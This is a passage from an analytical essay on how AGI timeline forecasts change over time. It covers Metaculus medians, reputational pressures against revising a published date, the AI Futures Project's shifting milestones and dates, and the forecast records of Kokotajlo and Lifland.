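The date an archive stored a copy of a web page is not always the date the page showed the figures in that copy. The numbers of forecasters and comments normally only go up, so they can be used to put the copies in the right order.

| Copy from | Median for general AI | 25% and 75% dates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 1, 2032 | July 2027 and April 2043 | 1,437 forecasters |
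| February 2025 | About April 2030 | | |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 and June 2045 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | | 650 comments |
| By October 2026 | November 8, 2030 | March 2028 and October 2036 | About 1,900 forecasters, 670 comments |
| Early December 2026 | April 15, 2030 | | About 1,900 forecasters, 686 comments |

Longterm Wiki, a reference site, holds the March 2026 copy.

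The median was October 2031 in the spring of 2023, later reached mid-2033, and is now only a year and a half earlier than in 2023. Comparing just the first and last dates makes it look slow to change, but the expected wait has shrunk from eight and a half years to under three and a half.

Between December 2024 and October 2025 the Metaculus median moved 17 months later. The passage of time without AGI could explain that shift, even if no forecaster became more doubtful. In December 2024 the pooled forecasts gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by July 2027. If five to eight percentage points of that 25% were for the ten months to October 2025, the median should have moved between seven months and almost two years later once those months passed without AGI.

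The February 2025 reading complicates this, because the median moved more than three years later between then and October. The passage of eight months can't explain a shift that large, so it looks like a reversal. This fits FutureSearch's chart, on which several individuals moved their dates later during 2025. However, a few enthusiastic visitors could have produced the early date in February, and one copy of the page can't rule that out.

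The median date moved earlier in 2026, so opinion must have changed, at least among whoever was forecasting. Between the October 2025 copy of the forecast and the one Metaculus showed by October 2026, the 75% date came forward by more than eight years, the median by two years and seven months, and the 25% date by less than seven months. Forecasters had mainly come to think a long wait was less likely, which the median only partly shows.

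The end of the series looks most like lag. The question page lists the AI Futures Project's November 10 update, which forecast AI able to replace human researchers in 2027, among the factors that should bring AGI closer. The median has moved about seven months earlier since the copy from before October, and it was still moving in December, when it went from April 29, 2030 to April 15 within a short time. The formula would produce this pattern if persuaded forecasters were returning a few at a time. It would also do so if most forecasters had returned but disagreed with the AI Futures Project, or thought that a machine able to do research would still need years to learn to assemble a model car. Metaculus could distinguish these explanations by recalculating the median using only people who forecast both before and after November 10.

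### Weakly general AI, about two years away

On the weakly general question the median kept its distance for a long time:

| Copy from | Median for weakly general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 11, 2026 | 24 months |
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | About 22 months |
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | Nearly 24 months |
| 2026, after February | April 11, 2028 | About two years |
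| By October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | A year or so |

Leong had also reported "a little over two years" in March 2023. The forecast stayed about the same distance away mostly because the date drifted later as time passed without AGI arriving. In December 2024, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of arrival by September 10, 2025. Seven months without the event should have made the median six months to a year later. By July 2025, according to Metaculus, it had moved less than five months later, so the forecasters had become slightly more optimistic about AI even though the published date moved later. The furthest-out median in the series was April 2028, in a copy stored by Longterm Wiki. The median in the next copy was seven months earlier.

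If that last copy really dates from October 2026, it also contains a sign of old forecasts. Its 25% date was September 23, 2026, so a quarter of the probability was on days that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some forecasters may have thought that a system had already met the criteria and that Metaculus would backdate the answer. Others had probably not returned to update their forecasts.

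Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, and in the same copy the median was 28.1. Adding that to September 2027, the median for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. A reader noticed the same conflict in March 2023. Medians don't add up exactly, and the milestones have different criteria, but the two figures also come from different groups of forecasters, who last visited at different times. Only 357 people had forecast the gap to superintelligence, against about 1,900 for general AI.

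## The reputational cost of changing a published date

A forecaster on Metaculus can move a date by several years and hardly anyone will notice. If a well-known researcher does the same under their own name, newspapers may report it, so the researcher might keep repeating a date they no longer believe. Unlike anchoring, which distorts what a forecaster believes, concern for reputation distorts only what they publish.

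### A price on every revision

In the simplest model, a forecaster revises a published date only when the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the harm to their reputation from being seen to change it. Suppose the gain in points is the square of the number of years between the date they believe and the date they last published, and a public change loses them 20 points. They would leave a four-year gap uncorrected, because correcting it would gain only 16 points, but they would correct a five-year gap, which would gain 25.

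If a forecaster's belief starts at 2045 and moves one year earlier every six months, their published date stays at 2045 for two and a half years and then drops to 2040, their current belief, in one step. Readers will attribute the whole five-year revision to that month's news, though that news moved the forecaster's belief by only one year. Quadrupling the reputational cost to 80 points only doubles the gap the forecaster will tolerate between belief and published date, to about nine years. But AGI forecasters face the embarrassment of a revision at once, and nobody can check their accuracy until AGI arrives, so the gain from revising may seem small to them even when the gap is wide.

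Baley and Turen (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, found that professionals who forecast US inflation for Bloomberg leave their forecasts unchanged for a time and then make large revisions. The survey suits the question because anyone with a Bloomberg terminal can see each institution's latest forecast and when it last changed. Between 2010 and 2019, only 43% of forecasters revised in an average month. They revised less often as the end of the year approached, although each month's data made the year's inflation easier to predict. They also often updated long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, which Baley and Turen take as a sign that forecasters value stability for its own sake.

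Baley and Turen then built a model in which forecasters update their beliefs continuously, face a fixed cost for each published revision and dislike being far from the average forecast. It reproduced the pauses and the jumps, along with some of the overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues had measured, because a delayed revision contains old news as well as new. The fixed cost could represent a wish to look steady, the effort of reworking a forecast, or reluctance to reveal private information, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. The cost also isn't very high for people who revise about five times a year, and it would have to be far higher to explain an AGI date that stays the same for a decade.

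### Looking like someone who knows

People who can't yet check a forecast's outcome may take large revisions as a sign that the forecaster is poorly informed, since someone with good information starts near the right answer and needs few corrections. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, reasoned that forecasters who understand this will compromise between being accurate and imitating the revisions of able forecasters. They rejected this theory after testing it on professional forecasts, although it seems well suited to AGI, where the audience has no outcomes to judge by. The forecasts were biased towards the patterns typical of forecasters with large errors, whom others would have no reason to imitate. Ordinary psychological bias fitted the results better.

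Reputation can also make people revise too much. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who decides repeatedly how much to invest in a project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager overreacts to their own information, because a bold response suggests that the information is good. Later the manager changes too little, because a large change would suggest that the earlier decisions were mistaken. If AGI forecasters behave the same way, newcomers will announce large changes of date and people with long public records will resist them. A test would have to allow for the possibility that veterans change less because they have already seen a lot of evidence, so each new piece should move them less.

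Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, worked out when a person will repeat an answer they no longer believe. In their model, some people always know which of two answers is right, and the rest rely on imperfect evidence. Someone of the second kind chooses an answer, and later evidence lowers their confidence in it to l, which is below one half. Switching would raise their chance of being right by 1 − 2l, but it would also reveal that they hadn't known. They keep the first answer if

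α × β ≥ 1 − 2l,

where α is the share of people who always know, and β is how much the person values being thought one of them, compared with being right. If half of all people always know, and reputation counts as much as being right, the person will repeat their first answer even when they think it has a 75% chance of being wrong.

In this model, the pressure to be consistent disappears when α is zero. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so an audience that understood this would think no less of a forecaster for changing the date. The pressure is strongest on forecasters whose followers credit them with special insight.

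In Falk and Zimmermann's first experiment at the University of Bonn, 64 people each estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Another 32 people each chose between two of these estimators for a third task, and earned more if the one they picked did well. They saw only how far apart each estimator's two answers were, and 75% chose the estimator with the smaller gap. The estimators had anticipated this. Their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a separate group of 72 people who had nobody to impress.

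Among those 72, people who gave consistent answers also tended to give accurate ones. Among the people competing to be chosen, consistency no longer went with accuracy, because poor estimators had made their answers consistent too. Likewise, the fact that a famous forecaster has never changed their AGI date may not be evidence of how much they know.

The second experiment is closer to revising a date. Fifty-four people looked at a bowl of 3,000 peas. Twenty-eight wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded, and the other 26 only looked. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth. That average was more accurate than about 82% of the written estimates. Yet the people who had written one down gave final answers that were, on average, about 500 peas further from the true number than those of the people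 who hadn't committed to an estimate.

Some of forecasters' reluctance to change a published date could be anchoring on their own earlier number. But Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, found that an internal desire to act consistently explained their results on commitment well. If that is right, embarrassment in front of other people is only part of the reason for the reluctance, and a forecaster who had written a date only in a private notebook would also feel some of it.

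### What audiences reward

Audiences can reward people for changing their minds. John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, studied 84 entrepreneurs pitching to investors in a competition. Only 20 gave way when the investors challenged them, but their odds of reaching the final were almost six times higher than those of the rest. Because the entrepreneurs who gave way may have been better ones, the researchers also ran an experiment in which 311 people read about an entrepreneur whose profit forecast had left out labour costs. Some read that he corrected the forecast, and others that he insisted it was right. Those who read that he corrected it thought him more intelligent (5.1 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) but less confident (4.5 against 5.7), and were more willing to send him to the next round.

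Whether people reward a change of mind depends on what they are looking for. In one study, participants chose between two debaters, one of whom had changed position after hearing contrary evidence. For a job as an engineer, 73% picked the one who had changed, but for a job as a motivational speaker only 49% did. It also matters whether people see the question as one of fact. In a study of 645 people, those who changed their view on capital punishment because of research findings got higher ratings for judgment than those who didn't. When the question was one of personal opinion and the contrary evidence was another person's view, changing earned lower ratings. A forecaster who moves a date because of new benchmark results may therefore be rated higher for it, but lower ratings are more likely if the public thinks AGI dates mostly express optimism or gloom.

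People in these studies predicted such reactions correctly, so misjudging their audience doesn't explain why they refused to change. John and colleagues think the reason is embarrassment. In their last experiment, 56% of people changed a stance when one person would evaluate them, and 51% did when twenty would. That small difference doesn't suggest that publicity is the main thing holding people back. The findings also need independent confirmation, because Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, in 2025 after concluding that there was misconduct in other papers. Gino disputes that conclusion.

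### A year in the title

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the group had written a first version in early 2024, when the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median. Some numbers, such as computing power, were easy to adjust later, but moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the group kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and "it would be annoying to change".

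Any change to the date in AI 2027 would have meant rewriting a long story. The group didn't hide the later date. Alexander's launch post had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. But more people see a title than the subtitle of a blog post.

Some people who shared the group's worries disliked the title. In an online discussion, one critic argued that it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention, at the expense of more cooperative people. Others defended it as memorable, and said anyone who thinks AGI is that close should say so loudly enough to be corrected if it doesn't arrive. Kokotajlo said the group had surveyed its members on the name. He had wanted a year in it because the scenario continued his 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, which had held up well. In hindsight, he thought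 only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Someone objected that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on superintelligence.

The year in the title caused trouble sooner than another participant had expected. This participant thought the year hardly mattered, because nobody would hold the title against the group if AI had obviously stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it hadn't.

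In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The group released a new forecasting model the next month. In January 2026 a Guardian story, reprinted as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described him and his collaborators as "backpedaling". It said 2027 had been a central estimate when the scenario was published, and quoted the first part of Kokotajlo's November post but left out the next sentence, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

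The AI Futures Project answered with a public correction. It objected that the articles had compared different statistics, and that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied the group was once confident of 2027. The group also added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed its website to show results from Kokotajlo's settings by default instead of Lifland's.

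Kokotajlo's date had moved later by two and a half years, which was worth reporting, but readers who knew only the title would have seen an ordinary revision as a failed prophecy. This is the harm that the reputational theories assume. It doesn't seem to have made the group slower to change its forecasts. Kokotajlo had already moved his date more than once in 2025, and three months after the headlines the group moved its dates earlier by about a year and a half. The title didn't change, and the group evidently still thinks that a year in the title is worth the trouble, because it named a later scenario *AI 2040*.

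### Dates kept for decades and dates reset every year

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and still gave 2029 for human-level AI in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He kept the date for 25 years, but his method gave him little reason to revise it, because he had based it largely on the falling price of computing power and that trend roughly held.

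Other forecasters have moved towards Kurzweil's date, and the Metaculus median for general AI is now April 2030. This shift is weaker evidence of his foresight than it looks, because his date is famous partly for having stayed plausible, and few people remember who made the 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has made AGI forecasts specific enough to check. At the end of 2011, he wrote in a blog post that his forecast for human-level AGI was still a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. In interviews in October 2023 and December 2025, he gave a 50% chance by 2028. In the second, he specified "minimal AGI", a system able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can.

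The median of Legg's 2011 distribution was about 2027. If Legg had learned nothing after that except that AGI had not arrived, the median would have drifted to about 2030 by the end of 2025. By still saying 2028, Legg in effect moved the forecast about two years earlier. Rapid progress would justify a revision in that direction, but repeating the same year for fourteen years hid it. Two years may still be too little, and the comparison assumes that Legg meant much the same thing by AGI throughout.

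Elon Musk often changes his forecast dates. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he expected this by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Since 2024 his forecasts have kept the event one or two years away.

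These resets have done Musk no obvious harm. Between the second and third of these statements, investors put billions of dollars into xAI, which he founded in 2023. They were buying part of a company, not a forecast, and they may have valued confidence, as participants in John and colleagues' study did in a motivational speaker. Audiences can also learn to discount such dates.

How much changing a date hurts a forecaster's reputation seems to depend on why people listen to that forecaster. A scientist or professional forecaster known for careful judgment has more to lose from a missed date than an entrepreneur whose followers expect ambition. If so, the people whose dates would be most useful have the strongest reason to give none, or to stop mentioning the one they gave. That would fit FutureSearch's remark that most famous figures in AI name no specific date.

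### Making revision cheaper

The embarrassment of revising a published date discourages small updates, which are associated with accuracy. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that people who updated their beliefs in small steps were better forecasters. Small steps may be a sign of skill rather than its cause, but a forecaster who waits until a change is large enough to justify the embarrassment can't take them.

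Revising on a schedule can reduce the harm that changing a date does to a forecaster's reputation. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues announced that they were tentatively planning to update their forecasts every quarter, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Updates followed in August and November. When readers expect a revision, it doesn't suggest that something has gone wrong. In the price model, this lowers the cost of a change and keeps the gap between belief and published date small. Readers can also learn from a scheduled update that changes nothing, because they know the forecasters looked again and kept their date.

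A schedule could create pressure to find something to change each time, and people already tend to overreact to weak news. The August update is reassuring because the group reported that its dates had hardly moved.

Publishing the inputs to a forecast also helps, because it turns a change of mind into smaller claims that readers can check. For their April revision, Kokotajlo and colleagues listed a new version of METR's time-horizon measure, results from three newly tested models and a faster estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers. He cut it from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A reader who doubts this last judgment can accept the other changes, enter a different figure on the group's website and see the resulting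 date. The list also helps readers see where a forecaster's wishes could affect the answer, since an impression of one model is much harder to check than a doubling time.

Audiences could make revisions less damaging to forecasters' reputations by ignoring how a forecast changed over time. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) examines how an employer should judge election forecasters who may distort their predictions to look skilled. Among rules that don't involve chance, the best one judges a single prediction made at a well-chosen time. Audiences could, for example, agree now to score every AGI forecaster on the distribution they publish on January 1, 2028, so that forecasters could revise before then without being marked down for it. But choosing the best time is easier for elections, whose dates are known. For AGI, it would require already having a good idea of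 when AGI will arrive.

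## Changing the milestone instead of the date

Forecasters can avoid revising a published date by changing what they expect to happen on it. Some may do this to save face, but it also happens unintentionally, because AGI has no settled meaning and people's idea of it shifts as they see what AI can and can't do.

### Two parts of a revision

Suppose a forecaster used "AGI" for milestone A in an earlier forecast and uses it for milestone B now. The change in their stated date is then

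change in stated date = (date now expected for A − date previously expected for A) + (date now expected for B − date now expected for A).

If a forecaster's change in belief and their new definition of AGI move the date by equal amounts in opposite directions, the stated date stays the same.

A forecaster can keep predicting the same distant date despite fast progress by adopting a more demanding definition of AGI. Imagine a sceptic who says in 2022 that AGI, meaning AI that can pass university exams and a long Turing test, will arrive in 2045. By 2026 the sceptic expects AI to do those things in 2028, but now defines AGI as AI that can do any office job, and expects that in 2045. The sceptic now expects the original milestone 17 years earlier, but the new definition adds 17 years, so their forecast for AGI is still 2045.

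Forecasters can keep a near date despite slow progress by adopting an easier definition of AGI. For example, a company head might say in 2024 that AGI, meaning AI that can do any office job, will arrive in 2028. Two years later they privately expect this in 2033, but now use "AGI" to mean AI that can do most programming, which they still expect in 2028. The Nordhaus test would not detect the five-year delay, because the published date was never revised.

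The size of each part depends on which milestone the analyst holds fixed. If the sceptic had expected in 2022 that AI able to do any office job would arrive in 2070, their forecast for that milestone would have moved 25 years earlier, not 17. The effect of the new definition would also be 25 years, so the two parts would still cancel out. Anyone who reports such a split should name the milestone they used.

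### What the definitions require

The Metaculus questions are the nearest thing to a checklist. For weakly general AI, one system must pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots. It must also do well on a test of common sense, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The general AI question is much harder. According to the criteria from Metaculus, a single system must be able to:

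- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and are trying to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

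Nothing on the list involves working on a project for months or discovering anything new. In April 2026, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, gave a 76% chance that its creator would find it absurd to call the winning system AGI. The market had only a handful of traders, so the figure means little, but the worry that the criteria are too weak is reasonable. The designer and researcher Andy Matuschak had the opposite complaint. He considered GPT-4 already "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", and the Metaculus criteria seemed to him to describe a weak form of superintelligence.

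AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute define their milestones by people's work instead of by tests. AI Impacts' HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, while the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP definition of AGI excludes physical work. LEAP also compares AI with how well professionals performed in 2025, so the bar won't rise as people get better tools. However, a footnote in the same Forecasting Research Institute post says AGI arrives when a commercial system first beats the best humans, instead of the 90th percentile, at nearly all non-physical work, with no limit on cost. The post doesn't explain why the two definitions differ.

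The AI Futures Project has mostly given up the word AGI and uses it only for a loose group of milestones. Its own milestones have precise definitions, but two of those definitions became easier to meet in 2025. The left-hand column below comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published alongside *AI 2027*, and the right-hand column comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

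| Type of work | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | *Superhuman coder*: on 5% of the company's computing power, 30 agents for every human researcher, each completing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder | *Automated Coder* (AC): on 5% of the computing power, gets as much done alone as the human coders would without AI |
| Research | *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR): does the best human researcher's job 30 times faster, again with 30 times as many agents | *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR): on 1% of the computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a team made up entirely of the best researcher's equals; must also be an Automated Coder |
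| All cognitive work | No equivalent below superintelligence | *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI): given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |

These definitions can't be ranked from least to most demanding. A TED-AI could do a lawyer's job and still fail the Metaculus question because it couldn't build the model car, while a system that passed every Metaculus test might be useless as a lawyer.

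One person's or one panel's dates for different milestones can be decades apart:

| Forecaster | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | HLMI: 2047 | Full automation of labor: 2116 | 69 years |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success: 2030 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100: 2050 | 20 years |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Weakly general AI: October 2027 | General AI: June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
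| Lifland, January 2026 | AC: 2032 | TED-AI: January 2035 | About 3 years |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | AC: late 2029 | TED-AI: December 2030 | About 1 year |

Most of the yearly revisions in the earlier sections are smaller than the gaps in the top three rows. Anyone who compares two dates without checking which milestone each refers to can easily mistake a different milestone for a revised forecast.

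### Milestones that moved

The AI Futures Project's headline milestone was the superhuman coder in April 2025 and the Automated Coder that December. The new milestone is easier, and the group adopted it just as its model's dates were getting later. With Lifland's settings, one version of the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The new model gave December 2031 for the same milestone, about five years later, but its headline date was late 2030 for an Automated Coder, almost four years later. The one-year difference between the new model's dates is approximate, because the 2030 date is the median of many simulations and the 2031 date comes from one run at median settings. The group compared the two models on the superhuman coder and mentioned the weaker requirement in a footnote.

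In November 2026 the group changed its headline milestone again, to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is harder than an Automated Coder. This time its dates were getting earlier. In August, Lifland and colleagues had published Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, which was November 2027. In November, they expected an SAR in 2027. Kokotajlo had given an SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029 in August, so his date for that milestone moved at least a year earlier. Readers who compared only the headline dates would miss most of this change, but the November post includes the August figure for an SAR.

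The November post's title puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", and the *AI 2027* scenario had also placed the arrival of an SAR in that year. But the scenario's SAR worked 30 times faster than the best researcher and was 30 times as numerous as the human staff, and the November 2026 definition requires neither. So the group has returned to 2027 with an easier milestone under the same name. There is also evidence, which doesn't depend on the definition of an SAR, that progress had caught up with the scenario. The group calculated from METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

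The group also changed an assumption behind its forecasts. Its documentation had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns from causes such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that from then on they would forecast dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to prove wrong, because a missed date won't count as an error if governments or companies slow AI down.

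Older records mix milestones too. In the AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's "AGI" medians, the 2050 entry from early 2020 is for HLMI, while the 2030 entry from that November is for the "point of no return". Mowshowitz describes that as the time after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome. It could come well before machines are better than people at everything, so some of the twenty-year drop may come from the change of milestone. Probably not much of it does, since by August 2021 Kokotajlo was giving 2029 for his "AI timelines" in general. The 2018 entry is based on a Metaculus question about human-machine parity. Kokotajlo had taken parity to mean something like TED-AI, but the question's criteria might be met earlier, so his forecast may have been for a later milestone than the one the question defined.

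The roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasts show how large the resulting errors can be. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. In 1999 he revised the date to 2040, which looks like a delay of thirty years from the supercomputer date and ten from the personal computer date.

Leaders of AI companies have been less consistent about which milestone they are predicting. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said the company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In October 2025 TechCrunch reported that Altman expected OpenAI to have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Predictions of these different milestones can't be checked against one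 another. A leader who says "AGI by 2030" one year and "superintelligence by 2030" the next has become much more optimistic without changing the date. Mowshowitz observes that forecasters now typically mean some form of superintelligence when they talk about timelines, so this shift may be common.

Anthropic predicted that what it calls "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research had to turn this prediction into testable criteria before judging it. In late 2025, Redwood put the chance that it would come true at about 6%, but a broader or narrower reading of "powerful AI" would have led to a different percentage. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted it to be more precise and to come with intermediate predictions. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder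 Jack Clark (2026) later chose a narrower milestone, a model that trains its own successor from start to finish. In May 2026 he thought this could happen within a year or two, though not in 2026.

The vaguest recent example is in the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry published on October 8. Most of its nine forecasts for the following year are fairly specific. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. Another, in full, is "AGI 2027." The report's editors will grade it themselves in 2027, but the *AI predictions for 2027* page doesn't explain what they will count as AGI. Vague wording has left them room in grading before. In 2025 they predicted that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery", and a year later they marked the forecast as partly right because people disagreed about how significant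 the discoveries were.

### Fair corrections and moved goalposts

The case for changing a definition is that the early criteria were only stand-ins for general ability. A person who passes a wide range of exams can usually hold down a professional job, so exams looked like a good test. Then models began to pass them without being able to do the jobs. Even Matuschak, who was willing to call GPT-4 an AGI, compared it to a well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks and called it amnesiac. An employer would not hire someone who forgot everything each evening, whatever their exam results. A forecaster who dropped exams as a criterion for this reason was correcting a mistake about what exams measure.

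Critics reply that this reasoning can continue indefinitely, because every system will lack something and a sceptic can always add the missing ability to the definition. An optimist can instead announce that AGI has arrived once a system meets some easier standard. Either way, no result could show that the forecaster was wrong.

A forecaster may change the milestone or only the way of measuring it. The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That definition stayed the same in 2026, but the group changed how it predicted when the milestone would be reached. In the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, cutting the required time horizon from three years to one removed about 1.6 doublings from Kokotajlo's forecast, or a little over six months at his assumed pace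 of one doubling every four months. That was about a third of the roughly eighteen-month shift in his median. The remaining year came from other evidence, including faster measured progress.

In August the group added a measure called coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was about 2 and that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. He also estimated that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives an arrival date of May 2028. Extrapolating time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates in the full model. Because the milestone had not moved, the group could check the three measures against each other.

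When a forecast's milestone changes, the direction of the change is informative but can mislead. The AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone twice, making it easier as its dates got later and harder as its dates got earlier, so both changes partly hid a revision. Forecasters trying to hide their revisions would do this, but so would honest forecasters who mostly write about whichever milestone seems a few years away, because their attention moves to harder milestones as the easier ones get close.

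How a forecaster treats the old milestone is better evidence of whether the change is honest. An honest forecaster gives a current date for it, or admits that it has been reached or missed. The AI Futures Project gave comparable figures both times. A forecaster who explains before a test why passing it will not amount to AGI deserves more trust than one who says so only after a model passes. A definition introduced after the result needs a reason that would have been convincing beforehand, such as the point about memory.

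### Keeping the old milestone in view

The simplest remedy is to fix the criteria in advance, with a date for the human baseline and an agreed judge. LEAP does part of this by using 2025 performance as its baseline. The AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, also agreed on a list of tasks to test AI's progress. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus judged that no 2025 system had solved more than four of them. His score is now out of date, but anyone can apply the same list to newer models.

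Even carefully defined milestones can be ambiguous. In comments on an AI Futures Project post, one reader objected that "virtually all cognitive tasks" is meaningless without a number for "virtually". The group's December 2025 post gives one, 95% of remote jobs, but in a footnote that many readers of later posts won't have seen. Another reader pointed out that companies may replace their engineers gradually, so it is unclear at what point this counts as an Automated Coder. This reader suggested tracking AI spending as a share of payroll, since labour laws affect when companies lay people off.

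Fixed criteria can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. When that happens, forecasters need a new question, but they should forecast both milestones for two or three updates to show readers how far apart the dates are and whether the gap is stable. Readers need that comparison to connect the new series to the old one without mistaking the switch in milestones for a revised opinion.

Forecasters can also publish how they convert a date for one milestone into a date for another. In April 2025, Lifland dated TED-AI by adding one year to his median for a superhuman coder. Conversions also go out of date. By January 2026, his gap between an Automated Coder and TED-AI was about three years, partly because an Automated Coder is an easier milestone than a superhuman coder and partly because the new model predicted slower progress after the Automated Coder.

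Converting between milestones with a single number also hides how uncertain the gap is. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027 and gave a median of April 2028 for superintelligence, about a year later. Their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. Adding a year to their coder date would give roughly their median, but it wouldn't show that they thought the wait could be as short as three months or longer than 70 years.

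## Slow drift and sudden jumps in individual forecasters' records

Surveys and platforms combine many people's forecasts, which can hide how any one person changes their mind. A long record from a single forecaster avoids this problem, but few people have left one. The two fullest are Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's. The AI Futures Project searched their old posts, comments and survey answers for their median dates for AGI. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that both medians had since moved earlier by about a year and a half. The last row of this table shows that change.

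| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 | | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
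| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Neither forecaster has kept the same date for very long. Kokotajlo's longest stretch without a change was two years at 2027, and Lifland named a different year in almost every forecast. If either of them updates too slowly, it will show up as a series of revisions in the same direction.

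### Lifland's five moves earlier

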